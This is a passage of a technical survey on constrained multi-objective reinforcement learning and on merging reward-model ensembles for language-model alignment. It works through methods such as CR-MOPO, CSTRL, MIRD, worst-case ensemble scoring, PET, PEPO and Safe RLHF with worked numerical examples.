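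### CR-MOPO: repairing violations as they occur

Gu and colleagues take a simpler approach to the limits. Their method, CR-MOPO, estimates the current policy's rewards and costs, then does one of two things:

- If every cost is within its limit, give or take a small tolerance, it improves the rewards. It chooses a step that makes the smallest weighted gain as large as possible, while staying near the weighted average of the gradients.
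- If some cost is too high, it ignores the rewards and takes a step that lowers that cost.

Like CR-MOPO, CoMOGA ignores the rewards when a limit is broken, but it also checks each planned step against the limits before then. CR-MOPO's updates don't take the limits into account until the policy has crossed one, so a policy whose best rewards lie near a limit will tend to go back and forth across it. CR-MOPO's weights also multiply the gradients directly, so a reward model with larger scores has more influence.

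The guarantee allows some violation of the limits. After T steps, CR-MOPO randomly picks one of the policies that passed its check. Gu and colleagues prove, again for finitely many situations and actions, that both the expected shortfall from a Pareto optimal policy and the expected excess over each limit are at most of order 1/√T. Training four times as long halves the bound on the excess but never brings it to zero. The theorem covers one policy for one choice of weights, so computing a set of policies requires repeated runs.

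The experiments used simulated robots, and most of them enforced the limits only after 40 rounds of training. On a humanoid task with a cost limit of 1.5, CR-MOPO scored at least 400 for moving left and about 600 for moving forward, against roughly 400 and 300 for LP3. Gu and colleagues also describe CR-MOPO as significantly better on a walking task with the same limit, where it scored over 800 for movement and over 600 for height, against a little over 250 and about 800 for LP3. The figures support that claim less clearly, because neither result dominates the other. They may just be different points on the same front, and a set should contain both. Gu and colleagues suggest that CR-MOPO does well because it pushes policies right up to the limits, and they advise anyone who wants more caution to set stricter limits.

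The harm from violations during training depends on where training happens. A simulated robot can fall over without hurting anyone, and a language model can produce harmful text that goes only to a reward model. But if the model learns from live conversations, violations by any policy tried during training can harm the people in those conversations.

### Thresholds that fill gaps in the front

Constraints also have a use that is easy to confuse with safety. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find policies that weighted training missed. Its method, C-MORL, first trains a few policies in parallel, each for a different fixed preference. It then looks for sparse stretches of the Pareto front, starts from a policy at the edge of one, and maximises a single objective while holding the others above thresholds.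 One rule the paper analyses sets each threshold no lower than the score of the policy ranked just below the starting one on that objective, so that the new policy cannot give up much of what the starting one achieved.

In the four-policy example, the first stage might find A, which scores (9, 2), and D, which scores (2, 9). Maximising reward 1 while requiring at least 4 on reward 2 would then give B, which scores (8, 8) and has a cost of 5. The same maximisation gave C earlier because a cost limit also applied, and C-MORL has none. C-MORL sets its thresholds from gaps in the current set and moves them from one gap to the next, whereas a safety threshold has to stay fixed. A developer could add a fixed cost limit to both stages, though Liu and colleagues present C-MORL as a way of covering the front and distinguish it from work on safety constraints.

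C-MORL does well on coverage. Its hypervolume was up to 35% larger than that of the best earlier methods, and the expected utility of its sets, which measures how well the best available policy serves users with varying preferences, was up to 9% higher. It also handled up to nine objectives, whereas Liu and colleagues say earlier methods typically manage two to five.

C-MORL assigns each user the policy with the highest weighted sum under that user's weights. This rule never selects C when A and D are available, so the second stage can find compromises that users will receive only if they look through the set themselves.

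C-MORL also gives no estimate of how much of the front it has missed. *Divide and Conquer*, by Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025), presents an algorithm, IPRO, that does. IPRO repeatedly picks a combination of scores and searches for a policy that beats it on every objective. If the search succeeds, IPRO can rule out everything that the new policy dominates and everything that would strictly dominate it. If the search fails, no policy beats the combination on every objective, within a tolerance. The remaining region shrinks each time, and its size limits how far any undiscovered Pareto optimal policy can be from the policies already found.

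IPRO also works for deterministic policies, which Röpke and colleagues consider preferable where a random choice could be catastrophic. It can require many searches, each of which may mean training a policy. If scores range over 10 points and the tolerance is 0.5, their formula gives a maximum of 39 searches for two objectives, 1,141 for three and 29,679 for four. Like C-MORL, IPRO has no separate safety limits.

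### CSTRL: staying within the limits while learning

Li and colleagues aim for the strongest guarantee of this group: with high probability, every policy that the learner tries meets the limits, from the first trial to the last. Their algorithm, CSTRL, has to select one point on the safe front for each preference, and it does so with a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation:

S(π) = μ · log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ · (Vᵢ\* + ι − Vᵢ(π)) / μ )

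Lower values of S are better. Vᵢ\* is the best score that any safe policy achieves on objective i, so Vᵢ\* − Vᵢ(π) is the policy's shortfall on that objective. The small positive constant ι keeps every term above zero. μ controls the smoothing. As μ approaches zero, S approaches the largest weighted shortfall, which is ordinary Tchebycheff scalarisation. With a larger μ, the smaller shortfalls count as well.

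The four policies from the earlier example show how it behaves. The cost limit is 2 and applies to the average cost, as in CSTRL, so mixtures that sometimes run B are allowed. The best safe score is 9 on both rewards. The table uses equal weights and μ = 1. It leaves out ι, which would add the same amount to every row here.

| Policy | Scores | Average cost | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | 1 | 3.53 |
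| C | (5, 5) | 1 | 2.69 |
| A and D, half the time each | (5.5, 5.5) | 1 | 2.44 |
| B a quarter of the time, the rest split between A and D | (6.125, 6.125) | 2 | 2.13 |

The last mixture is the best available at equal weights. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the best scores move to about (7.1, 5.1). A weighted sum with those weights would jump to the extreme mixture of A and B, which scores (8.75, 3.5).

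Li and colleagues prove that this formula reaches the whole safe front. The first half of their proof shows that every policy that minimises S for some positive weights is on the safe front. If another safe policy dominated it, that policy would have no larger shortfall on any objective and a smaller one on at least one, so its S would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible.

The other half shows that the formula can reach every point on the front of the achievable safe scores. When policies may act at random, these scores form a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. At any point on its front, a flat surface can touch the shape with all the safe scores on or below it. The curves along which S is constant bend, and their slope depends on the weights, so some positive weights make one of these curves touch the surface at exactly that point. Li and colleagues also prove, as Kubo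 and colleagues did for their method, that each set of positive weights gives just one combination of scores. The argument depends on the shape having no dents, so it does not cover deterministic policies.

### How CSTRL avoids unsafe trials

At first the learner doesn't know the rewards, the costs or the effects of its actions. CSTRL estimates them from experience, each with a margin of error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N after N observations. It adds these margins to the rewards, which makes rarely tried actions look attractive, so the learner explores them. It also adds them to the costs when it decides whether a policy is safe to run, so it judges safety by the worst plausible case.

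At the start, almost everything might be unsafe, so a learner that relied on caution alone would be stuck. CSTRL therefore needs a strictly safe policy that the developer already knows, with costs below every limit by a known amount. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule-based driving controller that keeps to low speeds. For a chatbot, a model that politely declines most requests might work.

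In each round, CSTRL computes a promising new policy and its highest plausible cost. If that cost exceeds the limit, CSTRL chooses at random between the new policy and the safe one before the episode begins, with the odds set to keep the average cost within the limit. If the new policy might cost 5, the safe one costs 1 and the limit is 2, CSTRL runs the safe policy three quarters of the time. As the margins shrink, it needs the safe policy less often. CSTRL also trains an extra policy for each objective, because the formula for S uses the best safe score on each one, which nobody knows in advance.

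"Zero constraint violation" therefore means only that the average cost over the random draw of a policy stays within the limit. As with the earlier mixture that included B, some episodes may still run a policy that exceeds the limit. In the first round, the new policy acts completely at random, so CSTRL assumes it has the highest possible cost. If that cost is 10, with the same limit and safe policy as before, the learner acts at random with probability 1/9. Li and colleagues also cover limits on single steps within an episode, but these too apply to averages.

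The second guarantee, on quality, is that after T rounds the returned policy's S exceeds the best possible value by at most an amount of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithms. Making this gap ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds. One term in the bound also grows with 1/(τ − γ)², where γ is the safe policy's cost, so starting from a very cautious policy helps a developer learn quickly. If the limit is 2 and the safe policy has a cost of 1.9 instead of 1, that term is 100 times larger, and offsetting the increase would take 10,000 times as many rounds.

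The bound also grows with the number of possible situations to the power 3/2. For a language model, the situation includes the whole prompt, so this number is astronomical and a developer can't use the bound to estimate how long training would take. Li and colleagues prove theorems but report no experiments, and we don't yet know whether something like CSTRL works with large networks.

PF-CSTRL, the preference-free version, is more useful for someone who wants a set of policies to choose from. It first explores without any weights, rewarding the learner for visiting situations and trying actions it is still uncertain about. It can then use the stored data to compute a policy for any weights, with no further trials. The gap is of order 1/√T + 1/√K, where K is the number of computing steps used for each policy. A developer could run the second stage for a few dozen sets of weights and offer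 people the resulting policies, all computed to meet the same limits.

### Without a known safe policy

Li and colleagues also analyse the case where the developer knows a safe policy but not its exact cost. The learner then runs only that policy until it is certain enough of the policy's margin below the limits. This takes extra time but preserves the zero-violation guarantee.

If no safe policy is known at the start, safety isn't guaranteed at first, because the learner has to find a safe policy by trying ones that may break the limits. Once it has found one, it proceeds as before, so every later policy is safe with high probability. The total violation stays below a bound that hardly grows as training continues, which is why Li and colleagues call it constant.

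A constant can still be very large. The bound on the length of the search is of order

(H⁴ · S² · A + n · d²) / ρ²

with H steps per episode, S situations, A actions, n limits, a maximum cost of d and a margin of ρ for the safest possible policy. For a small problem with 10 steps, 100 situations, 10 actions and a margin of 1, this comes to about a billion episodes. That is a worst case, and actual searches may be much shorter. But the theorem gives little comfort to anyone who has to be safe from the beginning and has no safe policy to start from.

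### Improving on a policy already in use

Developers often have a policy in service and records of what it did. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) uses such records to train a new policy without running any trials. Users specify how to trade the reward functions off against one another. The method then looks for a better policy under that trade-off, but requires that, with high probability, the new policy does at least as well as the existing one (the baseline) on every reward function.

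The name comes from an older method for a single reward, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. In that method, the new policy can choose an action more or less often than the baseline does only in situations where the records contain many examples of that action. Otherwise it copies the baseline's probability for the action, so it cannot exploit a high estimate that rests on a few lucky cases. Satija and colleagues tested their version on a grid-world task and on hospital records of sepsis treatment, where experimenting on patients would be unacceptable.

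If negative cost is one of the reward functions, the new policy's cost should be no higher than the baseline's. The new policy is then safe if the baseline was, but it may exceed the cost limit if the baseline did.

The condition also shrinks the set. Suppose the developer in the four-policy example currently runs C, with scores of (5, 5) and a cost of 1. The condition excludes B because its cost is higher, and A and D because each scores only 2 on one of the rewards. Mixtures of A and D qualify only if they run A between 3/7 and 4/7 of the time. The condition is reasonable if each reward stands for a group of people who should not lose out from an update, but it also gives whoever chose C a lasting influence over which policies can be chosen later.

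### Correct on average

All these guarantees concern the rewards and costs that the learner observes. Li and colleagues assume that each observation may be noisy, but that the average observation for each situation and action equals the true reward or cost. Averaging repeated observations then reduces the noise, so the margins of error can shrink. The other methods also treat the recorded scores as the quantities that matter.

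A learned cost model can be wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose it scores a certain kind of harmful answer at 1, while careful human judges would give it 4. If half of a policy's answers are of this kind and the rest have a true cost of 1, the average measured cost is 1 and the average true cost is 2.5. With a limit of 2, CSTRL would accept this policy, and collecting more data would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around the wrong figure. Its pessimism covers the uncertainty from having few observations but not a consistent error in the cost model.

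If developers knew that the cost model never underestimated a policy's average cost by more than 1.5, they could lower the limit from 2 to 0.5 and recover the guarantee. But this bound has to hold for the policies that training produces. Training can exploit a cost model's errors just as it exploits a reward model's, so a bound measured on the original policy's answers may not hold for the trained policy.

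Kim and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. In their experiments, the networks that predicted total rewards and costs tended to have large biases, which made the limits hard to meet, so they switched to a less biased kind of network. They could check the result against the simulator's true costs, whereas developers can check a learned cost model only against human judgement.

Satija and colleagues' condition compares the new policy with a baseline, which removes some of the error from the learned reward and cost models. If a model scores every response to a prompt too high by the same amount, the error affects both policies equally and cancels. Errors that differ between responses to the same prompt remain, so a new policy that gives more of the answers whose harm the cost model underestimates will pass as an improvement.

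## The case for merging the models into one cautious estimate

The methods that compute a safe set treat each reward model as a correct measure of something people want. If the reward models are instead competing estimates of one preference, each policy has a single true value. In the four-policy example, reward model 1 scores policy A at 9 and reward model 2 scores it at 2, so their errors on A add up to at least 7 points. The same holds for D. A menu of A, C and D then presents differences caused by model error as a choice between different things people want.

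Over-optimisation makes matters worse because training pushes the policies at the ends of the front hardest towards one model's high scores, and these are the policies whose reward that model is most likely to overestimate. Advocates of merging conclude that developers should become less certain when their models conflict, and should train on a single combined estimate that is low, or openly uncertain, wherever the models disagree.

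### Why multiplying the evidence fails

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies two conflicting reward functions learned from different sources. In its example, Alice says she wants healthy avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words may confidently infer that she prefers toast while one that learns from her choices confidently infers cake, so at least one is wrong, but nobody knows which.

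The textbook way to combine two pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule:

p(θ | evidence 1, evidence 2) ∝ p(θ) · p(evidence 1 | θ) · p(evidence 2 | θ)

Here θ is a candidate for the true reward function, and each of the last two factors, called likelihoods, is the probability of seeing that evidence if θ were true. The rule works if both likelihoods correctly describe how the evidence arises. A likelihood that describes this incorrectly is misspecified. For example, the system that learns from words might ignore the possibility that Alice mentioned toast to impress her friends.

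When misspecified sources conflict, every candidate fits at least one of them badly, and the result depends on how small the likelihoods of these bad fits are. Suppose Alice might want toast, cake or pasta, with equal prior probability. Her words have likelihoods of 0.97, 0.0001 and 0.03 under these candidates, and her choices have likelihoods of 0.0001, 0.97 and 0.03. The products are about 0.0001 for toast, 0.0001 for cake and 0.0009 for pasta. Once these are rescaled to sum to 1, pasta has a probability of 82%, although it fits both sources poorly.

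Combining the reports fails in a different way when they are bell curves. If each source reports the value of cake with a standard error of 1, the combined estimate lies halfway between the reports with a standard error of about 0.7, however far apart they are. Reports of 0 and 10 give an estimate of 5, which is implausible under either report, yet its standard error is smaller than theirs.

### What a merged estimate should do

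Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a distribution over reward functions that a system can act on while it learns more. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as price and travel time, and set out four requirements:

1. The sources may each have some features wrong. The distribution should therefore include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
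2. It should include all the trade-offs between features that lie between those of the two sources.
3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too.
4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often.

These requirements conflict, because someone who trusts what the sources agree on will want a narrow distribution, while someone who fears that both are wrong will want a broad one.

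The example for the second requirement shows what a single merged score leaves out. An assistant must book a flight for Alice, who said she wants the shortest one but has usually preferred cheap ones. Her words suggest a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her past choices suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her choices | Average | Lower score |
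|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −47 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −82 |

The $9 flight scores best on Alice's words, and the $1 flight scores best on her choices. The $2 flight comes first whether the assistant ranks flights by the average of the two scores or by the lower one, so under either rule it would book that flight without asking her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant keep all four flights as options and ask Alice first. There is a good case for asking, because the best flight depends on how much the assistant trusts each source. If it puts a weight of w on her words and 1 − w on her choices, the $2 flight is best only when w is between about 0.13 and 0.59. Merging the scores into one discards that uncertainty, so nothing prompts the assistant to ask.

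Asking is easy when the decision is about one flight. But a chatbot that asked whenever two reward models disagreed would be tiresome, and during training there is often nobody to ask. In those settings, the system has to use a cautious score instead.

### Merging behaviours

One could look for intermediate reward functions by averaging the sources' weights, but a source with larger numbers would then dominate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), looks for rewards that explain intermediate behaviour. It draws each reward function as follows:

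1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of behaviour in which each run comes from an agent that pursues source 1's reward with probability b, and source 2's reward otherwise.
3. Find the reward function that best explains the whole batch, on the assumption that a single agent produced it. This step is called inverse reinforcement learning.

Repeating the procedure gives a distribution of reward functions, each of which leads to behaviour with the same average amount of each feature as some mixture of the behaviours the two sources recommend. So if both sources would have a robot use soap on the dishes, every merged reward will too. Judged by the true reward, an agent that follows any merged reward therefore does no worse on average than one that follows the worse of the two sources.

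In the flight example, MIRD's mixtures leave out both compromise flights, so MIRD fails the second requirement. One of those flights costs $2 and takes 5 hours, whereas an even mix of the $1 and $9 flights averages $5 for the same 5 hours. The reward MIRD would infer is also odd, because a weighted sum that rates the $1 and $9 flights equally, and above the other two, has to treat higher prices and longer flights as better. With +1 for each dollar and each hour, the four flights score 10, 7, 8 and 10.

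A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", simulates agents that pursue every feature-by-feature combination of the two sources. It meets the first two requirements and a weaker form of the third, which applies only when all those combinations lead to the same behaviour.

### Results from a toy kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared seven ways of merging reward models in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any of these steps. The agent received a penalty for actions that would stop it from satisfying rewards it still treated as possible.

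In one test, one source valued cake at 3 and pasta at 1, and the other valued toast at 3 and pasta at 1. MIRD made dough, which keeps cake and toast available but rules out pasta. MIRD-IF kept the flour, because cake and toast might both be overrated. The better choice depends on how much one trusts the sources. Making dough is sensible progress if at least one source is right about the best dish, but only keeping the flour is safe if both are wrong.

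When both sources favoured cake, every method made cake except the bell-curve version of Bayes' rule. Its estimate for cake was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves about a 22% chance that cake is bad. In another test, one source gave toast a reward of 1 and the other gave cake a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the rewards always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to choose toast just because its reward was larger, but they sometimes did nothing because the inference step can wrongly treat dough as undesirable.

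These tests show how the methods differ, but they provide little evidence about language models, because the kitchen is tiny, its rules are known and its rewards are simple sums. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that in realistic settings even one draw from the distribution could take too much computation to be practical. Work on language models has mostly used a cruder method, a single cautious score for each response.

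### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to get that score from an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same purpose:

- the mean of the models' scores;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation. Here λ sets the penalty for disagreement and is not a Lagrange multiplier.

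Suppose five models give response P the scores 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and all give response Q a 4. P has the higher mean, 5 to 4, but Q has the higher minimum, 4 to 1. If we subtract λ times the variance from the mean, the ranking depends on λ. P's scores have a variance of 4 and Q's have none, so Q stays at 4 while P gets 3 with λ = 0.5 and 4.6 with λ = 0.1.

The minimum protects against over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The mean does not, because a very high score from one model can raise it. Both cautious rules also require the models to share a zero point.

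Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious score = −k · log( average of e^(−rᵢ/k) )

where rᵢ is model i's score. One can read it as a game against an opponent who shifts weight towards the models with the lowest scores, but has to pay for doing so at a price set by k. If k is very large, the opponent leaves the weights equal and the result is the mean. As k approaches zero, the opponent puts everything on the lowest model and the result is the minimum. For response P, the formula gives about 4.5 at k = 5 and 2.6 at k = 1.

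If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus 1/(2k) times the variance, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2k). For other shapes, the variance rule can be too harsh. With λ = 2, response P gets 5 − 8 = −3, although no model scores it below 1. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%. They still recommend the variance rule as a default, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when k is small.

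The formula has the same form as the one CSTRL uses to smooth the largest shortfall, but CSTRL applies it to a policy's average scores, while an ensemble rule applies to each response before averaging. The difference matters for the coin toss between A and D, whose average scores of (5.5, 5.5) beat C's. If every response from A scores (9, 2) and every response from D scores (2, 9), the minimum is 2 however the coin lands, and C wins with a minimum of 5. That seems right when the scores are rival estimates of one preference, because choosing randomly between two doubtful responses doesn't make either less doubtful.

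### Testing the rules against a "gold" model

Measuring over-optimisation takes many quality judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people. Coste and colleagues therefore used a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human raters. The gold model labels the comparisons, smaller reward models are trained on those labels, and a policy is trained to score well on the smaller models. The researchers can then check at every stage whether the gold score is still rising.

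The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. The smaller reward models ranged from 7 million to 1.3 billion, and each ensemble had five that differed only in their random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran versions with 25% of the labels flipped.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses (up to 12,500 here) and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, updates the policy itself. With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. There was no over-optimisation with the minimum or the variance rule, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

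With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. During training with noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean reward, but only about 20% under the variance rule. So the policy trained on the mean moved towards responses that the models disagreed about.

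For best-of-n with noisy labels and the same 44-million-parameter models, caution added almost nothing to the benefit of having five models. The gold model scored the ensembles' responses higher than those of single models 57.8% of the time under the mean, 58.3% under the minimum and 58.2% under the variance rule. Caution mattered more with PPO. With the largest reward models, the mean won 56.2% of comparisons and the variance rule won 63.1%.

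These are old results from small models, and the design favours merging because one gold model supplied every label, so all the reward models had the same target. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later took the minimum over three small output layers on one shared network. They found that this did about as well as three separate reward models and needed much less memory and training time.

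### Building caution into training

A more recent method, PET, makes a single reward model pessimistic instead of using an ensemble (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*). It repeatedly selects the response that the reward model scores highest out of 64, then trains the model to score these selected responses lower relative to ordinary ones while still predicting the human comparisons correctly. High scores therefore fall unless the data support them.

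Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of online posts, which a larger language model compared with human-written ones. Best-of-64 selection won 32.0% of these comparisons when it used the ordinary reward model and 39.2% when it used the pessimistic one. Without a KL penalty, PPO won only 7.2% with the ordinary model but 40.8% with the pessimistic one. PPO with the ordinary model and the usual penalty won 40.2%, so on this task pessimism replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it. The gain was clearer when models continued film reviews, where the true reward was known. PET with PPO scored 98.3 on that task, and the best rival method scored 95.0.

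*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the worst case to policies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into parts, trains one policy on each part, and bases each response's probability on the lowest that any policy gives it. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The lowest values are (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), which rescale to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) if we leave out a correction term. The second response, which both policies give a moderate probability, becomes the most likely, although neither policy ranks it first.

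For finitely many prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other responses badly. In experiments, ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO levelled off. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PEPO beat its starting version in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% and 69.7% for two other pessimistic methods. On two 7-billion-parameter models, however, using more than two policies made the results worse, because splitting the data left each policy with less to learn from.

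PEPO could also help decide when to ask for guidance. Its exact version samples responses from one policy and rejects many of those to which another policy assigns low probability, so it takes longer when the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" after too many rejections, but they leave the idea for future work.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) actively searches for disagreement by training a second model to construct alternatives that expose conflicts in an ensemble of preference models. It also steers the main policy away from responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit.

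### Bland answers and faulty vetoes

The main objection to taking the minimum score is that it favours answers no model scores low over answers most models score high. Suppose five models give an excellent answer the scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3, and all give a vague answer a 4. The minimum ranks the vague answer higher. If the fifth model is bad, its score has overridden four correct ones, and a policy trained for long on such scores will learn to give inoffensive answers. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

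In the extreme case, the minimum gives no guidance. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) analyses a setting in which every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). If each candidate gets a 0 from at least one plausible reward function, the minimum is 0 for all of them, even though some are good. Hanneke and colleagues instead learn to compare responses in pairs and run a tournament between the candidates.

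Defenders of caution can answer that the minimum is only the most extreme rule. With λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives the excellent answer a score of about 4.9, so that answer beats the vague one, while response P still loses to Q. But a softer rule also gives less weight to a single low score when that score is right. The scores 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3 look the same whether the fifth model is faulty or the response exploits errors in the other four. Developers need evidence from outside the scores to tell these cases apart.

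Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, bring in such evidence. They work with process reward models, which predict the chance that a partly finished solution will lead to a correct answer. Their method first learns how reliable each ensemble member is on different kinds of problem, by comparing its predictions with how often attempts to finish the solution succeed. Only then does it shift weight towards low predictions:

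weight of model i ∝ reliability of model i · e^(−rᵢ/k)

Suppose four models predict 0.8, a fifth predicts 0.1, and k is 0.5. If all five are equally reliable, the merged prediction is about 0.45. If the fifth has a reliability weight of 0.04 and the others have 0.24 each, the merged prediction is about 0.70. Taking the lowest prediction would give 0.1 in both cases. Qiao and colleagues report more accurate predictions and better problem-solving on tests that combine images and text.

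This addresses the veto problem well where a program can check answers and count how many attempts are correct. No program can count how often advice is kind or a summary is fair, so the reliability weights for such preferences would have to come from new human judgements, ideally of the unusual responses that training produces.

Favouring bland responses can also help. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise responses that look unusual to a reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and take a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 candidates was 81.1%.

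Yu and colleagues also tried ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response. With 512 candidates, this worked nearly as well as the penalty on the school problems and better on two other test sets. On hard reasoning tasks, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalty and 22.1% with typicality alone. So the penalty helped partly by offsetting a poor reward model's scores. Typical answers to mathematics problems are often correct, but this reason for preferring them doesn't apply to short stories.

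Letting one model veto a response is also easier to defend for harm than for quality, because a false alarm only loses a useful answer, while a missed harm could hurt somebody. When several cost models estimate the same harm, the equivalent of taking the minimum reward is taking the maximum cost, so a single high estimate can put a response over the limit. A developer could reasonably use the maximum for cost and a less cautious rule for reward. The ensemble experiments here tested cautious reward estimates without a separate cost limit.

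Someone still has to decide how cautious to be by choosing λ or k. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same choice for uncertain models of an environment, where a fixed penalty needs careful tuning and can restrict later exploration. Its method, HiP3, treats predicted reward and uncertainty as two objectives, returns a Pareto set of policies with different levels of caution, and then selects among them according to the situation. A developer could do the same with an ensemble of reward models. Every policy in the set would aim at the same estimated preference, so choosing between them would mean deciding how much risk of error to accept.

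## The case for training one policy under fixed constraints

Developers usually ship one model to everyone, so if they train a set of policies, they still have to choose one. Merging the reward models produces a single policy, but the merged score sets no level at which harm becomes unacceptable. Advocates of fixed constraints would state the requirements first, then train one policy to be as useful as possible while meeting them.

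One argument for this order is that high rewards should not make up for exceeding the safety limit. Suppose a developer scores each policy in the four-policy example by adding its two rewards and subtracting its cost. B gets 8 + 8 − 5 = 11, A and D get 10, and C gets 9, so training picks B, the only policy over the cost limit of 2. Subtracting twice the cost would put A and D first, but a policy over the limit could still win if its rewards were high enough. A fixed limit excludes any such policy, however high its rewards are.

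A threshold is also easier to check than a weight. Anyone who has the cost model and a sample of prompts can measure a trained policy's average cost and compare it with the stated limit. A weight of 0.5 on cost can't be checked this way, because it doesn't determine how harmful the resulting policy will be.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. An annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide privately how to weigh the two. Annotators also agreed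 more when asked separate questions, at 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% on a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with this penalty for each pair:

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost of the more harmful answer, c₂ is the cost of the other, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms grow when the model gives an unsafe answer a negative cost or a safe answer a positive one. The labels therefore make zero cost the boundary between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone cannot do.

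Dai, Pan and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, although an average can hide unsafe answers. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers.
2. PPO changes the policy to raise (reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ), with the usual KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the updates from growing with λ, the Lagrange multiplier.
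3. The algorithm compares a running average of the cost with the threshold τ and updates the multiplier: log λ becomes log λ + α · λ · (average cost − τ).

With λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the threshold raises λ by about 8%, and an average cost 2 points below it lowers λ by about the same amount. The penalty for harm therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once the policy is within it.

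### Three rounds of training in 2023

The team ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often gave harmful answers. Each round used new answers and new labels to train the reward and cost models. From the second round, the team also added prompts designed to provoke harm. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round.

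Helpfulness also improved in human comparisons, by 364 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, people would prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time. Harmlessness rose by 238 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 80%.

These results show that one policy can improve on both measures, at least when it starts from a weak model. How much the multiplier contributed is unclear, because the prompts and labels also improved. The threshold was also less fixed than the method's description suggests, since it was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

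A comparison within the first round better isolates the effect of the multiplier. Dai, Pan and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared their answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than Safe RLHF.

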